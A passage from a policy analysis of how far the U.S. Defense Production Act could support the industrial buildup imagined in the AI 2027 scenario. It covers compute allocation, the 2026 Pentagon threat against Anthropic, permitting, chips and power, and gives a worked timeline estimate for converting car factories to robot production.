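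The team's more recent work puts less weight on a race. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the team's July 2026 plan, in which the United States and China jointly control the supply of new AI chips and send them all to data centers that both countries can audit. The plan treats this control as easy because only a few companies design the chips and only a few factories make them. That is reasonable, but such control only decides who receives the chips, as an allocation order under the DPA does.

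### Existing capacity and new capacity

The scenarios mix tasks that need different things from industry.

| Assumption | Date in the scenario | What it needs | Nearest power in the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain gets most of its rivals' computing power | November 2027 | Data centers that already run | Priority rating or allocation |
| Special economic zones | From February 2028 | Land, power and exemptions from other laws | None |
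| 100,000 robots a month from a tenth of American car factories | Between February and mid-2028 | New tools and parts in existing buildings | Funded orders, with ratings on parts |
| A million robots a month | Mid-2028 or the end of 2028 | Many more converted or new factories | Title III |
| A 100-gigawatt cluster | About 2030 | New chips, power plants and power lines | Title III |

The computing plan looks most like an ordinary use of the Act. Suppose a cloud company rents out 100,000 AI chips, and the Pentagon places a rated order for the use of 50,000 of them. The company could probably switch those chips to the Pentagon's work within weeks, because they are already installed and powered. Its other customers would have to share the remaining 50,000. OpenBrain gains in the same way in the story, where its computing power grows two and a half times while the world's total stays the same.

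The legal route is harder than the engineering. OpenBrain has a Pentagon contract, and if that contract were rated, OpenBrain would have to pass the rating on when it ordered computing time from other firms. But a supplier may reject a rated order from a company that produces the same thing itself, and OpenBrain runs its own data centers, so the Commerce Department would have to override that exemption or issue an allocation order.

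Neither step would make OpenBrain the owner of the data centers. The Act's power to requisition property ended in 1953, so the sale in the scenario needs the sellers' consent. The merger of staff needs it too, because Title I does not cover employment contracts and officials could not assign a rival's researchers to OpenBrain. In the scenario, the executives agree. The transfer might then take a few months, mostly for security work and connecting the machines. If they refused, the government might quickly get priority on some computing time but spend much longer in court over the rest. Congress would also have to renew the Act at least once for it to be in force in November 2027.

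Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, predicts heavy government involvement in AI companies but not full nationalization.

### How officials have applied the Act to AI companies

When the government first used the Act on AI companies, it required only information. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, used Title VII to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training, their safety tests and their protection of model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Three months later, the companies were about to start sending in safety test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). That is fast for a new federal requirement, but the companies already had most of the information. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

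The second case involved much stronger powers. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those limits, but in January Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported that Amodei had repeatedly raised ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI.

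The Pentagon dropped the threat within days and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead. It never issued an order under the Act, so there is no invocation date from which to measure a lag. The threat led lawyers to work out what the Act might require of an AI company. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the answer depends on what the government asks for.

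| Demand | Legal position | Technical work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Priority access to the existing model | Well established | Little |
| The same model without the company's limits on use | Disputed | Little |
| A retrained model without its built-in safeguards | Weakest for the government | New training and testing |

**Priority access** means the government's requests come before other customers' requests. The Pentagon has long used ratings to buy software and computer services, and nobody in the dispute challenged this power.

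**Changed terms** are harder to classify. The government could argue that Claude is the same product whatever the contract permits, and that the Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that its limits are part of the service and that it sells no version without them. The regulation helps Anthropic a little, since a supplier may normally refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad allocation language arguably favors the government, though the allocation power is largely untested.

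**Forced retraining** looks much more like an order for a new product. The government could argue that the Act covers it, because the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology. But James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, thinks the law would need to state clearly that companies must accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily supply. Courts also tend to distrust claims of vast authority based on ambiguous laws. In one of the FBI's iPhone cases, a magistrate judge refused to order Apple to help unlock the phone because Congress had chosen not to grant that power. The government would have a firmer basis under the DPA, which does authorize compulsion. A retraining order would also raise an unsettled free speech question, since a company might argue that its training choices express its values.

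These legal disputes also affect speed. A company facing criminal penalties would probably comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. The government might therefore get access to a model and lose it within the same week. Retraining would take longer even if a court allowed it, because engineers would have to prepare data, train the model and check that it still worked. Staff could also resign.

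Hegseth's threat could have worked without a formal order, and Rozenshtein suggests Hegseth may have intended that. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. *AI 2027* relies on the same kind of pressure when the rival executives make a deal rather than fight. Looking only at formal orders would miss some of the Act's influence on AI companies.

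### Zones and permits

The DPA does not let a president create a special economic zone, and it contains no general waiver of permit requirements. The administration claimed in the California oil case that the Act overrides state law, but that claim was unresolved in May 2026, so a planner who needs certainty can't rely on it to set up a zone.

Federal money can even add a step, because the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they approve, fund or lease land for many projects. The rocket motor plants in Arkansas and Virginia needed a NEPA assessment after they received DPA funding.

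The closest real proposal to the scenario's zones is the Institute for Progress (IFP) think tank's plan for "special compute zones" for clusters of up to 5 gigawatts. *Establishing Special Compute Zones* suggests federal land, where local governments have limited control, and sites near existing nuclear plants or coal plants that are due to close. These plants already have heavy-duty grid connections, which could save years. Building on federal land avoids many state and local permits but makes projects subject to NEPA, as ChinaTalk's *Energy* discusses. That discussion also includes a proposal to use the DPA to speed up permits. The Act might help an agency pay for staff or equipment, but its priority ratings move orders up a supplier's queue and do not apply to permit applications.

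Most of the tools for a zone are in laws other than the Defense Production Act. Anthropic, which would benefit from faster construction, has proposed leasing land owned by the Departments of Defense and Energy, reviewing the environmental effects of data centers as a group, and using the Department of Energy's powers over transmission lines to avoid lengthy state reviews. A July 2025 executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, is meant to speed up federal permitting. A permitting bill that Heatmap described in 2026 would narrow environmental and historic-preservation reviews and set deadlines for lawsuits.

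States control much of the rest. In April 2026 President Trump found that the weak electric grid threatened national defense. Less than three months later, New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) explains that federal regulators oversee the wholesale power market while states largely oversee retail rates and local lines. No single institution can decide both how to plan for a data center that may never open and who pays for it.

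Congress could remove many of these obstacles with one law. In 2005 it let the Secretary of Homeland Security waive any legal requirement that would delay building barriers on the border. A similar power for AI zones would do far more than the DPA to produce the conditions in the scenario. Congress might pass such a law quickly if legislators were frightened enough, but *AI 2027* also describes a public that mostly wants AI development to stop.

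### Chips and electricity

A priority rating can move an AI company to the front of an American chip factory's queue, but it can't bind a factory in Taiwan. In *AI 2027*, Taiwan's TSMC makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips in August 2027. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the government might run an AGI program securely, warns that moving the supply chain to the United States "will take years". TSMC's experience supports this. It announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, although it already had the designs, the customers and the money.

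Electricity is more flexible, because developers can choose faster but more expensive sources. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* describes how the AI company xAI rented mobile gas generators for its Memphis data center instead of waiting for grid power. The generators cost much more to run than a large power plant, but they already existed. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that Microsoft signed deals in 2026 for more than 5 gigawatts of generating capacity that serves data centers directly.

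Private orders have supported part of Aschenbrenner's forecast. Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Meta ordered ten gas plants for a Louisiana data center planned at 7.5 gigawatts, and that developers had proposed more than 250 gigawatts of new gas capacity nationwide. But both figures are for planned capacity, and developers often plan more than they build. Some also ask several utilities to connect the same project, so forecasters can count it more than once.

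Nuclear power would take longer. Arnab Datta, an infrastructure policy specialist, told Lawfare that building out the supply chain alone could take a decade, including the time to train workers.

The Energy Department could use Title I to give an AI project priority for electricity, but that would take electricity from other customers. Planned data centers in the mid-Atlantic region served by the grid operator PJM total 48.5 gigawatts, about 30 percent of the region's peak demand in summer 2025. Sofi cites an estimate that the same region has half the country's aluminum capacity and 55 percent of its titanium capacity. In a war, giving a data center there a priority rating could take power from the metal plants that supply aircraft and missile makers.

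### A worked forecast: 100,000 robots a month

*AI 2027* makes a claim about car factories that is specific enough to test. It says the United States builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. In the scenario, conversion begins in February 2028 and total output reaches a million units a month by mid-year, so output must reach the first 100,000 a month within about five months.

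Some of the checklist answers favor the scenario. Money is plentiful, because investors value OpenBrain at $10 trillion and factory owners are eager to join. Several companies already make robots in large numbers by 2027. The new factories and the Pentagon want every robot they can get, but the scenario has no signed contract with quantities and delivery dates, only a projection.

Parts are a bigger problem, because a robot needs motors, gearboxes, sensors, batteries and chips, and a car factory makes few of these itself. If each robot uses 3 kilograms of magnets, of which 30 percent is the rare earth mixture NdPr, then 100,000 robots a month would need 90 tons of NdPr, about a quarter of what MP Materials produced each month in the third quarter of 2026. A million robots a month would need 900 tons, more than two and a half times MP's output. A better design might use fewer magnets or none,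 but another part could then limit production.

The estimates below are judgments based on earlier cases. They assume a determined government, ample money and the engineering methods of the mid-2020s. Stages overlap, so each figure is only the time that the stage adds to the total.

| Stage | Low (months) | Middle | High | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying or contracting for the factories | 0.5 | 2 | 6 | Low matches GM's 12-day ventilator contract; in the high case, owners or unions hold out |
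| Finishing a design suited to mass production | 0 | 3 | 9 | In the low case, a tested design exists on the first day |
| Getting machine tools and refitting the factories | 3 | 9 | 18 | Toolmakers had a 22-month backlog in 1951, but factories can reuse some tools |
| Waiting for motors, magnets and other parts | 1 | 6 | 18 | High case requires new parts factories |
| Raising output to 100,000 a month | 2 | 6 | 12 | Armored truck makers took six months to reach 1,000 a month |
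| **Total** | **6.5** | **26** | **63** | |

If they started in February 2028, factories would reach 100,000 robots a month in August 2028 in the low case, April 2030 in the middle case and May 2033 in the high case. The low and high cases are unlikely, because every stage would have to go very well for the first and very badly for the second. Even in the low case, factories would reach that rate a month or two after the scenario's date, and they would make only a tenth as many robots as the scenario assumes.

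The step from 100,000 to a million robots a month is harder to explain. If carmakers built one robot in place of each car, a million a month would take every car factory in the country. Robots could instead build more robot factories, but the race ending suggests that a robot economy would double in about a year if it had to supply itself. At that rate, a tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings, would take more than three years. Trade with the rest of the economy would shorten this, but the scenario still depends mostly on taking over existing factories, and it needs far more than a tenth of the carmakers' plants.

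### Could the record be misleading?

No use of the DPA since 1950 was an all-out effort, so the record doesn't show how quickly one could produce goods. Even the Korean War program was a deliberately long buildup, and most later awards were small, averaging about $14 million under Title III in recent years. By contrast, 0.1% of OpenBrain's imagined value would be $10 billion, enough for a company to order machines from every supplier at once, pay workers for three shifts and build two versions of a plant in case one fails.

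World War II shows how fast American industry and government can move when the need is more urgent. Carmakers stopped building civilian cars in February 1942 and turned to tanks, engines and aircraft. American factories built about 19,000 military aircraft in 1941 and 86,000 in 1943. Congress passed the first War Powers Act 11 days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. A government that believed it was about to lose a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every intellectual task, might act with the same urgency. In that case, the slow awards for heat pumps and cobalt would be a poor guide to its pace.

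*AI 2027* starts from this wartime conversion and assumes that superintelligent AI could run it about five times faster, although its authors stress that they are very uncertain. In the story, AI systems watch workers through phone cameras and tell them where to install each part, while other copies track every supplier. As a modern example, *AI 2027* cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's remark that Elon Musk built a huge data center in about a tenth of the usual time, though its authors take this "with a massive grain of salt".

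The wartime comparison supports a shorter forecast, but American aircraft makers had begun expanding before the country entered the war, to fill British, French and American orders. Ford began building its bomber plant at Willow Run in the spring of 1941 and did not reach high output until late 1943, roughly 30 months later. A fivefold speedup would cut that to six months, close to the scenario's pace. The forecast therefore depends on whether AI could speed up the whole process that much, including the parts that don't involve thinking.

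Let *F* be the number of months that AI cannot shorten, and let *k* be the speedup for everything else. The middle case above then takes *F* + (26 − *F*)/*k* months. If AI makes every stage five times faster, *F* is zero and the total is 5.2 months, which nearly matches the scenario. If nine of the 26 months are spent waiting for machines and parts, and the other 17 go five times faster, the total is 12.4 months, and no further speedup of those 17 months could bring it below nine.

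AI could probably shorten much of the kind of work done in earlier cases, such as the 22 months of preparation before construction of the rocket motor plants began. It might finish the drawings and applications in days and spot a missing part before it stops the production line. It might have found the fault at the Parachute Creek shale plant much sooner. AI could also help officials by checking bids, drafting contracts and warning them about suppliers three tiers down that are about to run short.

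Other steps depend less on intelligence. A foundry needs time to cast and machine the frame of a large press, and a ship needs weeks to cross the Pacific. In a rare earth refinery, the solution has to pass through a long line of tanks. If a missile part must survive a year of storage in a damp climate, engineers can estimate the result by testing it at higher temperatures, but someone must decide whether to trust the estimate. Judges, governors and factory owners may also refuse to hurry, however good the plan is.

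AI might eventually shorten some of the physical steps by inventing a process that needs no large press or rare earth magnets. Robots could work through the night and build the next set of machines. But these gains would come mostly after the first wave of robots, which would depend on existing toolmakers and parts suppliers. A forecaster can therefore expect very fast growth later and still expect the first year or two to look like earlier industrial mobilizations.
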